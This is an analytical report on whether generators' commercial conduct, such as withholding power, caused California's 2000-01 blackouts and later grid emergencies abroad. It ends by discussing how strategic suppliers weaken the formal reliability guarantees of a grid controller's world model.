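The finding is fairly robust, at least for some days, because the unused power exceeded the blackouts by a wide margin. On March 20, Dynegy, Reliant and the AES/Williams partnership left at least 522 megawatts unused in Southern California in every blackout hour, while the blackouts there never exceeded 252 megawatts. Even if half of the unused power was unavailable for innocent reasons, the rest would have been enough to cover the blackouts. The margin was much smaller on March 19, when the same three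 companies left between 423 and 501 megawatts unused and the southern blackouts ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, so a modest error could change the conclusion for that day.

### What the operators' logs record

The logs of the grid operator and the plants give some idea of the companies' motives, but a confidentiality agreement prevented the CPUC from naming the companies.

In November 2000 the operator ordered one company to start several units for the next day. The company would not look for staff until it knew whether it would be paid for starting them. It called the problem one of supply and demand, and told the operator to reduce demand. It then declared the units out of service for lack of staff, and they stayed off for more than two weeks. In December another company refused to start 580 megawatts of generation without a guaranteed price. The operator insisted, and minutes later the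 company called back to say that air quality rules made the plants unavailable.

The second of these episodes looks very much like a false report, but neither happened on a day when ordinary customers lost power. Another episode, on May 7, did. According to its log, a plant returned to service at 4:27 p.m. The operator asked it for a total of about 100 megawatts at 4:37 and 4:44, and was told both times that the unit had broken down. At 4:45 the operator blacked out 300 megawatts of customers. The plant accepted similar requests after 5:07. Its 100 megawatts would have made the blackout a third smaller, but the CPUC says the company's trading office had failed to check whether the plant was ready, which may have been carelessness.

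In the month after January 18, when the grid was in continuous emergency, the CPUC counted 262 times that companies declined the operator's instructions for "economic considerations". The companies had set the prices themselves, in bids submitted only minutes or hours earlier. It's difficult to think of a good commercial reason for this. Fear of non-payment might explain a few refusals, but a company with that fear had no reason to submit a bid.

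### The replies, and the revised figures

The companies rejected the study at once. A Duke spokesman called the accusations "blatantly false" and said the operator had controlled the company's plants on the days in question (World Socialist Web Site, 2002). Mirant complained that the CPUC had not produced a promised account of when and why plants were out of service, according to the trade magazine EC&M.

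The operator partly agreed with both sides. Its spokesman confirmed that it had sometimes told suppliers to hold power back, but added that at other times "the generators simply weren't offering power that was available". In written comments, it agreed that companies had failed to bid all their capacity and had ignored instructions. It denied having full control of the plants, saying it could direct a plant to run but couldn't force it to. It also warned that its outage records might be inaccurate before January 2001 and were suitable only for a general picture.

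The California Public Utilities Commission (2003) answered these comments in a supplement the following January. Its staff compared the operator's records with reports from inspectors they had sent to many plants during the crisis, and allowed for the time that plants need to restart after an outage. The number of blackout hours counted as avoidable fell from 16 to 14 out of 16 in Southern California, and from 15 to 10 out of 23 in Northern California. The Los Angeles Times' *State Finds More 'Suspicious' Plant Outages* described the changes as slight. That is fair for Southern California, but in Northern California the avoidable share fell from 65 to 43 percent, which is no longer a majority.

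The supplement also weakened one of the study's most striking examples. CPUC had pointed out that on May 8 Duke alone left 916 and 1,055 megawatts unused in two hours when blackouts totaled 400 megawatts statewide. The operator now confirmed that it had reduced output at Duke's plants during that day's blackouts. Duke put the reduction at up to 600 megawatts. If the full 600 applied in the first of those hours, it leaves only 316 of Duke's unused megawatts unexplained, less than the 400-megawatt blackout. The commission's staff found the operator's reasons incomplete but could not establish which plants it had turned down, or for how long.

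But the staff also found more outages that looked odd. In January an operator at the Alamitos plant in Southern California opened the wrong valve during a test and shut down a unit that was producing 432 megawatts. The grid operator had asked plants to avoid maintenance that day. The unit stayed off for about sixteen days. Even if the shutdown was deliberate, the unit was south of Path 15 and could have done little for Northern California, where the January blackouts took place.

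Federal inquiries took years and produced mixed findings. A staff study covering about 60 percent of the outages in December 2000, described in a press report that Consumer Watchdog republished, cited no example of a plant kept out of service for business reasons. Reliant was delighted with the study, but consumer advocates called it a whitewash. By March 2003 FERC had received new material from parties seeking refunds, which it said indicated that generators "may have engaged in physical withholding". Electricity Forum's *FERC clears companies of intentional outages* reports that FERC later cleared Duke and several smaller companies of deliberately shutting plants, while its inquiries into the other four large generators continued. Duke argued that it had little to gain from shutdowns because it had already sold much of its power under long-term deals.

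CPUC also had a stake in the outcome. It had ordered the utilities to sell the plants and had helped keep retail prices down during the shortage, so a finding that blamed the plants' new owners was convenient for it. That is a reason to read its conclusions carefully, though the hourly figures came from the operator's data.

### Drought, old plants and unpaid bills

*The California Electricity Crisis* (Sweeney, 2002) puts most of the blame on politicians and treats the companies that owned power plants as one cause among many. Electricity use had grown across the western states while few companies built new plants. Low rainfall then reduced the region's hydropower, which California relied on for imports. The restructuring law had capped retail prices, and state regulators had steered the utilities away from long-term contracts, so the utilities were exposed when wholesale prices rose. Sweeney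 argues that the governor first failed to act and then overreacted.

The state relied heavily on its old gas-fired plants because of the drought. FERC staff found in November 2000 that plants other than dams had produced 24.9 percent more power across the West in July than a year earlier, and that little spare capacity seemed to remain at peak times. Unplanned outages had also risen sharply. Machines that run harder break more often, and operators can't always shut them down for repairs when they should. After such a summer, an engineer might therefore expect roughly the high outage rate that CPUC found suspicious.

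Harvey, Hogan and Schatzki (2005) tested this idea in *A Hazard Rate Analysis of Mirant's Generating Plant Outages in California*. They used data from before the crisis to model how the chance of a breakdown at Mirant's plants depended on how hard the plants were running, then predicted how often the plants would fail during the crisis. The predicted outage rate was above the historical average, as expected, but the actual rate was significantly lower than predicted.

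Three of the five companies owned plants only in Southern California, so any northern plants in CPUC's study belonged to Duke or Mirant. With Path 15 full, false outages at those plants are the most direct way the five companies could have caused the January blackouts. The evidence on Mirant makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a few false reports might not show up in an average, and Harvey and Hogan had worked as consultants for Mirant.

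Unpaid bills directly reduced the supply of electricity. Hundreds of small independent plants sold their output to the utilities, and many shut down in the spring of 2001 because the utilities had not paid them. The large generators gave the same reason for holding back. Reliant argued that for a time the state's Department of Water Resources would not guarantee payment in the operator's markets.

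The California Public Utilities Commission was not persuaded. The companies had kept selling to the utilities as the utilities' finances collapsed, and from December they could add a premium to their bids to cover the risk. Once the state was buying, the law ensured that the department would recover its costs. The Commission's answer is weaker for mid-January, when the utilities were insolvent and the state was only starting to buy, so sellers had real reason to worry. They had less reason by late March, which was also when the companies' unused power could have made a difference. But old debts remained unpaid, and a company might reasonably hesitate to supply more to a market that still owed it money.

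The utilities' own trading made matters worse. They bought too little power in the day-ahead market and left the rest to the last minute, when a price cap applied. The shortfall sometimes reached 12,000 megawatts. Knowledge Problem's *California Puc Study Of 2000-2001 Blackouts Adds Little Substance*, a post on an economist's blog, criticised the study for ignoring this practice and the generators' costs. When utilities buy this way, a plant that needs hours to start may get no order the day before and so not be ready when the operator needs it. Reliant gave almost exactly this explanation for its idle plants. The commission's staff replied that everyone knew the day-ahead market had broken down, so Reliant should have started its plants anyway. The utilities blamed the generators for offering too little power or bidding too high in the first place.

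CPUC thought the summer of 2001 supported its case. Although demand is higher in summer, blackouts nearly stopped after June, when FERC ordered generators to offer all their available power at capped prices. The timing is suggestive, but Californians were making a remarkable effort to save electricity at the same time, and the state had by then taken over buying power for the utilities. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects.

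### What the economists were arguing about

Many economists who studied California's crisis found that companies had used market power. But nearly all of their evidence concerns prices, and most of it comes from the summer of 2000, before the statewide blackouts.

Economists usually measured market power against a competitive benchmark. They estimated what each plant cost to run, worked out which plants would be needed to meet demand if every company offered its power at cost, and took the running cost of the most expensive plant needed as the competitive price. Using this method, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, whose work CPUC summarised, concluded that market power accounted for nearly 60 percent of the rise in total electricity costs from about $2 billion in the summer of 1999 to about $9 billion in the summer of 2000.

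Joskow and Kahn (2001) reached a similar result in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power*. For June 2000, their benchmark was $77 per megawatt-hour, while the actual price averaged $167. For August, the figures were $81 and $180. Their benchmark accounted for fuel and pollution permit costs, so those costs alone could not explain the difference.

They then checked whether companies had withheld power. For hours in June when prices were high enough to make running the plants profitable, they compared each company's output with what its plants could have produced after normal breakdowns and reserve duties. Reliant, Dynegy and the AES/Williams partnership produced noticeably less than they could have in Southern California. Duke did not, and it stood to gain very little from a higher market price because it had already sold about 90 percent of its potential output at agreed prices. This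 contrast is probably the best evidence in the dispute, because the companies faced the same weather and market rules but had different incentives.

Scott Harvey and William Hogan replied that idle plants have innocent explanations. Starting a steam unit is slow and costs money, so its owner must decide before knowing the price and will sometimes guess wrong. They gave the example of a unit at the Alamitos plant that ran on June 17 and lost money over the day. Joskow and Kahn checked the rest of their sample and found that this was the only such loss in 660 cases. They argued that if forecasting were so difficult, owners would also have more often made the opposite mistake of starting plants that turned out to be unprofitable.

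That is a good answer on start-up costs, but it doesn't settle whether the reported breakdowns were real. Joskow and Kahn conceded that all the outages might have been genuine and that they could not prove any particular unit had been withheld. But they thought the gap was large enough to put the burden of proof on the generators. Hogan and Harvey insisted in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power in California* (2001) that nobody could settle the matter without examining the reasons for every outage and every decision not to run.

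Both pairs had ties to the industry. Southern California Edison, which was buying power at these prices, supported Joskow and Kahn's work. Hogan and Harvey's consulting clients included Mirant, Reliant and Williams.

Joskow and Kahn have the stronger argument about prices. A pattern across many plants and hours can show that prices exceeded competitive levels even if nobody can say which breakdowns were false. But a blackout happens in a particular hour and place, so showing that withholding caused it requires evidence about the plants that could have served those customers in that hour. Joskow and Kahn admitted they lacked that evidence. High prices can also come from economic withholding, which usually takes no power off the grid.

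High prices could still lead to blackouts indirectly. Market power helped raise wholesale prices, and the cap on retail prices left the utilities to absorb the increase. They ran out of money and stopped paying, and some sellers then stopped producing. The commission's staff argued that the generators' own conduct had helped create the credit crisis they were now using as an excuse. This argument can hold even if no company withheld power on the day of a blackout, but it depends on the retail cap, because utilities that could have passed on their costs would probably have stayed solvent.

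### The Enron call

The clearest evidence of intent concerns Enron, which was not among CPUC's five companies. In February 2005 the *New York Times* reported on recordings of Enron's traders that a public utility in Snohomish County, Washington, had obtained in a legal dispute. In a call on January 16, 2001, a trader asked an employee of a Las Vegas power plant to "get a little creative" and come up with a reason to shut down. The employee suggested maintenance, as if for a forced outage, and the trader agreed. The plant went out of service the next day, when Northern California had its first blackouts of that winter.

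The call is strong evidence that a trader asked for a false outage and got one, but much weaker evidence that the outage caused the blackout. The plant could produce only about 50 megawatts, and the grid operator cut off 500 that day. Las Vegas also connects to California's grid in the south, so any power from the plant would have arrived below Path 15, which had almost no capacity left to carry it north. Restoring the plant would probably not have kept the power on in any San Francisco neighbourhood. The recording is still a reason not to take reported outages at face value, since this one would have gone into the records as an ordinary breakdown.

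### How much of the blame withholding can bear

Withholding was not the only cause of the blackouts, and nobody has proved that it contributed to the ones in January. The power that the companies are known to have left unused was in the south, while the January blackouts were in the north, and nobody has shown that enough of the northern plant outages were false to make a difference. Withholding could plausibly have contributed indirectly by raising the utilities' costs, since they had just run out of money, but the cap on retail prices contributed to their losses as much as the companies' bids did.

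The case that withholding contributed to the blackouts is considerably stronger for March and May. There was enough unused power, Path 15 had room to carry it, and the companies had failed to offer much of it. Even after the commission's staff lowered their count, they judged 14 of the 16 southern blackout hours avoidable. Some of the plants were surely idle for innocent reasons, and the operator was partly responsible on May 8. But on a day like March 20, much of the unused power would have to have been idle for innocent reasons for the blackouts to be unavoidable. Physical withholding very probably contributed to some of these blackouts. It is less certain that the companies did it to raise prices, because the studies with the best evidence of that motive looked at the previous summer.

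Calling withholding a contributing cause does not make the other causes less important. On March 20 the operator was short by a few hundred megawatts at most. Another few hundred from the five companies would have kept everyone connected, but so would the same amount from small plants that the utilities had failed to pay, or from fuller reservoirs in the Northwest. When a shortage is that small, several failures can each be necessary to cause it, and there is no sensible way to divide the blame into percentages.

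## Have other supply emergencies come from commercial behaviour?

Commercial behaviour has contributed to other supply emergencies since California's in 2000 and 2001, but none closely resembles it. In Germany in 2019, companies sold power they did not have, and a regulator fined two of them. In South Australia in 2017 and California in 2020, customers lost power partly because of ordinary commercial decisions, though official accounts also cite heat, bad forecasts and market rules. The Iberian blackout of 2025 was by far the largest, but it resulted from poor voltage control rather than a shortage of power.

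### Germany, June 2019

On three days in June 2019, the German grid ran far short of power while plenty was for sale. *A day-ahead market model for power systems* (Stankovski, Gjorgiev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shortfall reached nearly 6,000 megawatts on the first day and nearly 10,000 six days later. The four companies that run the transmission grid used up their reserves, bought power on the exchange and imported emergency supplies from neighbouring countries. They also disconnected large users on interruptible contracts. Ordinary customers kept their power, but the frequency fell across the European grid, and the operators called the situation "very tense", Clean Energy Wire reported.

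The federal government told parliament in *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung* (Bundesregierung, 2019) that enough capacity had been available throughout. On June 25, the third of the three days, 7,000 megawatts of plants and flexible demand were still on offer. The gap arose in the accounts of trading companies. In every quarter of an hour, each company has to match the power it buys and produces with the power it sells and consumes. If it falls short, the grid operators cover the difference from their reserves and charge the company an "imbalance price". This works only if the price is high enough that companies would rather buy the power themselves.

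In June 2019 the imbalance price was too low. The grid operators' first analysis, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), explains that power for single quarter-hours cost up to €1,300 per megawatt-hour on the exchange, while the rules tied the imbalance price to the much lower average for the whole hour. If the exchange price is €1,000 and the imbalance price is €300, a company that is short because of a bad wind forecast saves €700 per megawatt-hour by not buying. A company that isn't short can sell power it never intends to produce, pay €300 for the reserve that covers the sale, and keep the other €700. The first company neglects a duty and the second deceives the market, but the grid operators have to find the missing power in both cases.

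Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, treated these as separate offences. Bundesnetzagentur (2020) found that five companies, including Centrica, Statkraft and Optimax Energy, had not kept their accounts properly balanced, and the finding served as a warning. The regulator also searched more than a hundred million trading and account records for deception. It identified 21 suspicious situations and opened cases against three companies (Bundesnetzagentur, *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market*, 2020). A year later it fined Energi Danmark €200,000 and Optimax €175,000 for offering electricity that they neither had nor meant to obtain. The companies could still appeal (Bundesnetzagentur, *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market*, 2021).

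The regulator's announcement gives no megawatt figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall the fined companies caused. The weather may have contributed on the first two days. The operators' analysis mentions a fast-moving thunderstorm front that disrupted wind forecasts. On June 12 the exchange also closed for an hour of maintenance just as solar output was climbing, which made it harder for traders to correct their errors. The German government later denied that errors in renewable forecasts explained the imbalances. For June 25, the operators found no significant forecast error and thought trading behaviour had been decisive. That day is the best evidence that trading alone can exhaust a large country's reserves.

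Eight days later, the economics ministry published its assessment of whether Germany would have enough power in 2020 and several later years. The target was a 99.94 percent probability of meeting demand, and the calculated probability was 100 percent. The calculation may well have been correct, since it concerned whether enough capacity would exist. But under a grid specification that relied on it, a market that had just run through its reserves three times in a month would have passed.

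### The same bet in Britain

In Britain, traders can lawfully sell power they don't intend to produce, or buy power they don't intend to use, and on average this seems to help the grid. Cary and Morstyn (2026), in *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders*, studied companies that trade electricity without owning plants or supplying customers. These companies bet on the difference between the market price and the imbalance price. Britain's imbalance price generally follows the cost of the most expensive action the operator needs to balance the grid, so it is high when power is short. A trader who expects a shortage can profit by buying power in advance and leaving it unused. The purchase probably leads a plant to generate more, which reduces the shortage.

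Cary and Morstyn simulated Britain's balancing from 2021 to 2024 without these positions. They estimate that the traders reduced the total volume of imbalances by 16 to 20 percent and saved the operator £347 million to £396 million. The savings are less certain than the volumes because the simulation does not include how prices in the earlier markets would have changed without the traders. It is also hard to judge the worst hours from a four-year total, though the traders also reduced the typical size of the swings by an estimated 13 to 17 percent.

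They also cite a test of a similar trading strategy on German data from 2017 to 2019. The strategy would have made money without helping the grid, because German imbalance prices gave traders the wrong incentive. The difference between the two countries therefore seems to come mainly from their pricing rules, and less from how honest their traders are. Germany has since changed how it calculates the imbalance price, and the president of the regulator that approved the change said it was meant to stop "the wrong kind of incentives" (Bundesnetzagentur, 2020).

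### California, August 2020

California had rolling blackouts again on August 14 and 15, 2020, during a heatwave across the western United States. On the first evening, 491,600 customers of the three big utilities lost power for between 15 minutes and two and a half hours, and another 321,000 lost it the next day, according to The Columbian. On August 15, the grid operator, CAISO, ordered only 500 megawatts of demand disconnected at 6:28 p.m. and cancelled the order 20 minutes later, when wind output rose by more than that amount, according to FERC's (2020) timeline.

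CAISO and two state agencies found "no single root cause" in their preliminary analysis, which CAISO published. The Troutman Energy Report summarises the three factors they identified as the extreme heat, shortfalls in planning, and certain practices in the day-ahead market. CAISO announced in January 2021 that the final report confirmed these findings.

Companies that supply customers had bought less power for the next day than those customers would need, much as California's utilities had done twenty years earlier. Traders were also making convergence bids, which are financial sales or purchases in the day-ahead market that they reverse the next day. A financial sale can make the next day look better supplied than it is, because no power plant backs it. CAISO runs a second check after the auction to catch such gaps. CAISO's market monitor explained that an earlier change to the market's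 design had unintentionally caused this check to hide the gaps and to indicate that California could support more exports (CAISO, 2020).

Companies scheduled large exports from California when the state was about to run short. CAISO (2020) lists these exports among the causes, along with a weather-related line outage that reduced import capacity by about 650 megawatts and the sudden loss of several large gas units. Enron had also exported power from California during a shortage, but the exporters of 2020 were acting on a signal from the market's own check. None of the three factors in the official analysis is misconduct by a supplier.

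Stankovski and colleagues describe a similar case in Switzerland in May 2019, when an error in forecasting the network's capacity led to the export of a third of the country's generation to the German market, which overloaded many parts of the grid. Because the forecast was wrong, this could happen without the sellers doing anything improper.

### An idle turbine in South Australia

On February 8, 2017, during a heatwave, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) ordered 100 megawatts of customers in South Australia to be disconnected. Twenty-seven minutes later, it gave permission to reconnect them (AEMO, 2017). The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) reported that the local network company disconnected about 300 megawatts because of an error in its system. Some 90,000 customers lost power.

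At the time, one of the turbines at Pelican Point, a gas-fired plant in Adelaide, was idle. Its owner, Engie, told a parliamentary committee that the turbine had been unviable for years (MacLennan, 2017, *Second turbine used in SA load shedding event*). Engie had notified AEMO that 165 megawatts of the plant's capacity was unavailable, more than the 100 megawatts of demand that AEMO needed to cut. If the turbine had already been running, AEMO would probably not have had to disconnect anyone.

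But AEMO's *System Event Report South Australia, 8 February 2017* (2017) records that demand was higher than forecast, wind output was lower, and other plants had broken down. The market price reached A$13,440 per megawatt-hour at 6:30 p.m., enough to pay for almost any plant, but by then the turbine would have taken too long to start. The AER thought that better forecasts might have given AEMO more options, such as ordering Engie to make more power available. AEMO did order the turbine to run at 3:05 the next afternoon, when it expected another shortage, according to its report on the direction.

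Leaving a loss-making turbine shut down is not in itself manipulation, as long as the owner tells the operator the truth about it. When the AER published its account, it was still assessing whether the disconnections had complied with the rules.

A similar problem with start-up times appeared on a larger scale in South Korea. The Korea Power Exchange, which runs the country's grid, began rolling blackouts at 3:11 p.m. on September 15, 2011, The Korea Times (2011) reported. More than 1.6 million homes lost power. According to AFP's *S.Korea minister blames blackout on weather, reports* (2011), the responsible minister said officials had underestimated demand in unusually hot weather and miscounted the available supply, and that the exchange had overlooked the five hours that power plants needed to start. The minister blamed public officials, not a company's commercial decision, so the blackout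 isn't evidence of withholding.

### Voltage in Spain and Portugal

The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people in less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Digital Substation reported that Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity demand, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal.

An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report on the April 2025 blackout in March 2026. The official summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, lists causes including oscillations on the grid, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in plants' output, and plants disconnecting. Voltage rose quickly, which led more plants to disconnect, and the grid collapsed.

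Companies' conduct mattered mainly through reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Power plants adjust it to raise or lower the voltage. Several conventional plants provided less than 75 percent of the reactive power that the Spanish operator had requested at critical moments, according to pv magazine's account of the final report. The panel also criticised the operator, which could not see in real time how far the plants were falling short. According to its press slides (ENTSO-E, 2026), the panel's mandate was to investigate "from a technical perspective", so a finding that a plant gave too little support does not establish that its owner broke the law or profited.

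Prices may also have contributed to the changes in output. Owners of solar plants often have good reason to cut production when the price falls below zero, and many may do so at once when a new trading period starts. In an early analysis, the Electric Power Research Institute, EPRI (2025), noted a sudden change in frequency of about 0.05 hertz at 12:30, three minutes before the collapse, and suggested that the market interval might have caused it. Plants being turned down or disconnecting might equally have caused it. ENTSO-E's summary lists the rapid reductions in output without attributing them to prices, although it recommends keeping market mechanisms aligned with the grid's physical limits.

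The blackout suggests that even a purely physical specification has to account for how companies behave. Keeping voltage in range is a physical requirement, but a controller can meet it only if plants supply the reactive power it requests. A proof would have to assume that they do, or show that voltage stays in range when they don't.

### What a ban on manipulation would miss

Most of these emergencies could still have happened even if a specification had assumed, or a regulator had somehow guaranteed, that no company would manipulate the market.

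| Emergency | Conduct that contributed | Would a perfect ban on manipulation have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2017 | An owner kept a loss-making turbine shut | Probably not |
| Germany, 2019 | Some companies sold power they did not have, and others left their accounts short | Only the false sales |
| California, 2020 | Companies bought too little in advance and scheduled large exports | No |
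| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Some plants gave too little voltage support | Nothing in the official summary suggests that it would |

The shut turbine was a response to prices, the Californian exports followed from a faulty market rule, and the false sales in Germany were deliberate abuse. These causes overlap, since the false sales would have been unprofitable if Germany had priced imbalances properly. A regulator has to separate them, because it would be unfair to fine a company for following a badly designed rule, but an operator who is short of power has the same problem whatever the cause.

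A market can make a grid less secure even when everyone in it behaves well. Stankovski and colleagues simulated a standard test grid divided into three zones. In one version, a central planner chose the cheapest dispatch that respected every line's limits. In the other, plant owners, who deceived no one, bid to maximise their profits without seeing the lines inside their zone, and a simulated operator then corrected the overloads. Both versions faced the same initial equipment failures. Total unserved demand was 64 percent higher with the market, largely because of a few big cascades.

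The result depends on an invented grid and a comparison with an ideal planner, so the percentage shouldn't be applied to a real country. It also doesn't hold for every event. One cascade cut off 71 percent of demand under two other common dispatch methods but did little damage under the market version. Still, the simulation gives a fair reason not to test a controller only on the dispatch a central planner would choose.

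The simplest way to include companies in the world model is to let each plant's availability vary between zero and full capacity. This would have covered the turbine in South Australia, but not the exports from California or the shortage in Germany, where plants were available but companies had not bought enough of their power. To cover those cases, the model would also need to include how much power companies can export and how far their purchases can fall short.

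### How rare these emergencies are

Most power interruptions are unrelated to commercial behaviour. According to the Bundesregierung, the average German customer lost power for 12 minutes in 2016 and 16 minutes in 2017, mostly because of faults in local distribution networks. The emergencies of June 2019 would have added little or nothing to this average, because ordinary customers stayed connected.

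The share of large outages with commercial causes is much harder to estimate. Outage records usually show which equipment failed, or that generation was short, but not why a plant was idle. The cases here don't provide a percentage either, since most were included because somebody suspected companies or market rules. They do support the claim that commercial causes are rare.

Average minutes without power also make rare emergencies look smaller than they are. German demand is very roughly 60,000 megawatts, so an hour-long blackout of 1,000 megawatts would add only about one minute to the national average, although each affected customer would lose an hour. In Spain, restoring the grid took 16 hours. A customer who waited that long was without power for as long as the average German customer would be in 60 years at the 2017 rate.

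The stronger the guarantee, the rarer commercial causes must be before a specification can leave them out. The earlier example's limit of one in a million per hour allows about one violation every 114 years, whereas Germany's operators ran out of reserves on three days in a single month. A developer who wanted to promise anything close to that limit for the adequacy of reserves could not leave out traders' behaviour as too rare to matter.

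## What happens to a guarantee when suppliers act strategically?

The case for including companies begins with Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement that the world model cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. Covering extra behaviours doesn't make a proof unsound, but a proof that omits a real behaviour may fail when that behaviour occurs.

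Nobody can reliably predict a trading desk, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes even sound abstractions of physical laws as challenging to construct. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and understandably, and suggest a nondeterministic list of possible behaviours instead. Such a list doesn't require predicting what the companies will do, so the words "where feasible" don't seem to excuse leaving them out.

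Their formal definition lets engineers combine such a list with ordinary statistics. For each state of the world and each action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions. On a grid, the probabilities can come from breakdown statistics, and each choice an owner could make can add another distribution to the set.

### Ten units and one owner

Suppose that a grid has ten generating units of 500 megawatts each and a demand of 4,000 megawatts, so it needs eight of them. Each unit is broken 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. The grid falls short only if at least three units are broken at once. The other possibilities are:

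- No unit is broken: 0.95¹⁰ = 59.874 percent.
- One unit is broken: 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 31.512 percent.
- Two units are broken: 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ = 7.463 percent.

These add up to 98.85 percent, so the probability of a shortfall is 1.15 percent. Now let one owner keep some working units idle.

| Units idled | Breakdowns that cause a shortfall | Probability of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | Three or more of ten | 1.15% |
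| One | Two or more of nine | 1 − 0.95⁹ − 9 × 0.05 × 0.95⁸ = 7.1% |
| Two | Any of eight | 1 − 0.95⁸ = 33.7% |
| Three | None needed, as seven units are too few | 100% |

The machines' reliability and the controller's software have not changed, but a verifier has to report the worst case that the world model allows. If the model allows the owner to idle one unit, the best possible guarantee is 7.1 percent, and restoring the 1.15 percent guarantee would take an eleventh unit. If it allows the owner to idle three, no guarantee is possible.

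### When idling a unit pays

Suppose the owner has four of the ten units, each unit costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run, and the market price is $50. With all four running, the owner earns 4 × 500 × ($50 − $40) = $20,000 an hour.

If the owner idles one unit, 1,500 megawatts are left to sell. This raises profit if the new price p satisfies 1,500 × (p − 40) > 20,000, which means p must exceed $53.33. With two units idle, the condition is 1,000 × (p − 40) > 20,000, so p must exceed $60. These thresholds assume that all four units work and that the owner sells everything at the market price. A price rise of less than 7 percent can therefore make it profitable to idle one unit, which makes a shortfall six times as likely.

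Whether the price rises that far depends on the other six units. Suppose four cost up to $50 to run, the fifth costs $55 and the sixth $70, and the price jumps to a cap of $1,000 when supply falls short. The table shows what the owner gains by idling one unit, depending on how many of the rivals' cheaper units have already broken down.

| Cheaper rival units broken | Price if the owner runs all four | Price if the owner idles one | Owner's gain per hour | Supply left over |
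|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $55 | $2,500 | 500 MW |
| One | $55 | $70 | $15,000 | None |
| Two | $70 | $1,000 | $1,380,000 | 500 MW short |

A power plant's owner gains most by withholding supply when the grid has the least spare capacity. Failure rates that treat breakdowns as independent are therefore misleading in the hours when people most need the guarantee.

The same problem affects outage records. Suppose the owner idles one unit whenever exactly two of the ten have broken down, which happens in about 7.5 percent of hours. Every hour with two or more breakdowns then ends in a shortfall, so the probability of a shortfall is 8.6 percent. An engineer who studied the records would correctly find that units were unavailable 5.7 percent of the time on average, instead of 5. But putting 5.7 percent into the calculation that assumes independent outages gives a shortfall probability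 of only 1.7 percent, about a fifth of the true figure.

This case is extreme because an owner who caused blackouts this regularly would soon attract investigators. A more cautious owner might idle a unit only when one rival unit was broken, and the grid would then fall short only if something else went wrong.

### Weather and other shared causes

Breakdowns aren't fully independent even when every owner is honest. When planners calculate reserve needs, they usually assume implicitly that breakdowns are independent and equally frequent in all seasons, as *Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America* (Murphy, Apt and colleagues, 2018) points out. *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events* (Murphy, Sowell and Apt, 2019) rejects the assumption of independence and lets the chances of failure and recovery vary with temperature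 and demand. Carnegie Mellon University describes research on 25 years of data from PJM, the largest grid operator in North America, and cites the 2014 Polar Vortex as a sign that failures are correlated.

Large simultaneous outages can be far more common than they would be if generators failed independently. *A national view of correlated outage risks* (Deyoe, 2024) identifies 11 days in NERC records from 2016 to 2023 on which more than 14 percent of the generating fleet was on forced outage. If 500 equal units each failed independently 5 percent of the time, an outage of 14 percent would be more than nine standard deviations above the average and would practically never happen.

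Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019) found in *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* that the risk of a cascading blackout rose as failures became more correlated in space. They simulated the Polish grid and an invented grid based on the geography of the western United States. According to *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026), research on grid risk is now moving from isolated failures towards correlated and cascading ones.

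Engineers can do a lot to protect a grid from weather. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) reports that better preparation and power transfers between regions helped to avoid planned blackouts. Unlike a cold snap, a trading desk can choose to withhold a plant because reserves are low. An owner who does this usually wants money rather than to break the grid, but the most profitable hours are often the ones in which the grid is weakest. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testing is likely to be inadequate when people are actively trying to defeat a safety measure, because they may be better than the testers at finding its weaknesses.

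### Do real outages follow profits?

Companies on the Nordic exchange Nord Pool must announce losses of more than 100 megawatts that last over an hour. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk, in *Strategic withholding through production failures*, found that each one-euro increase in the price raised the number of reported failures by 5.2 percent for gas plants and 6.3 percent for oil plants. Because withholding also affects the price, they used temperature and precipitation in place of actual prices. But cold weather can also break machines, as the American research indicates, so part of the effect may come from real breakdowns.

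*Strategic Capacity Withholding Through Failures in the German-Austrian Electricity Market* (Bergler, Heim and Hüschelrath, 2016) separated strategic failures from non-strategic ones and found that higher prices increased only the strategic kind. Cold weather or overwork would probably have increased both, so this is better evidence of withholding, provided the paper sorted the failures correctly.

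Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets*, set reported outages aside and looked for plants that were available, and apparently profitable to run, but idle. They modelled when each of 40 German coal and gas units would have run from 2019 to 2024 if its owner had taken the price as given. They then estimated what the owner would have gained by withholding one megawatt:

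gain = δ × (G − Q) − (p − c)

Here δ is the price rise caused by withholding one megawatt, G is the company's total output, and Q is the amount it has already sold at a fixed price. The last bracket is the profit lost on the withheld megawatt, which is the market price p minus the running cost c. If a large company has 4,900 megawatts exposed to the market price, δ is €0.04 and the lost profit is €1, the gain is €195.

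Withholding would have been profitable in 18 percent of the hours examined for each unit. In half of all the hours examined, it would have lost at least €13 per megawatt, but in the best 1 percent it would have gained at least €32. The odds that a unit was suspiciously idle rose by about 1 percent for each euro of potential gain. A unit has an estimated 11 percent chance of being idle when withholding would lose €94, and a 70 percent chance when it would gain €195.

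The 11 percent is a reason for caution, since hardly any owner would deliberately give up €94 per megawatt. Much of the apparent withholding must have innocent causes that the model misses. The potential gain also explains only a small part of the variation in idleness. Still, random errors in the model would not make idleness rise steadily with profit. Xu and colleagues may also have missed some abuse because they accepted every reported breakdown as genuine.

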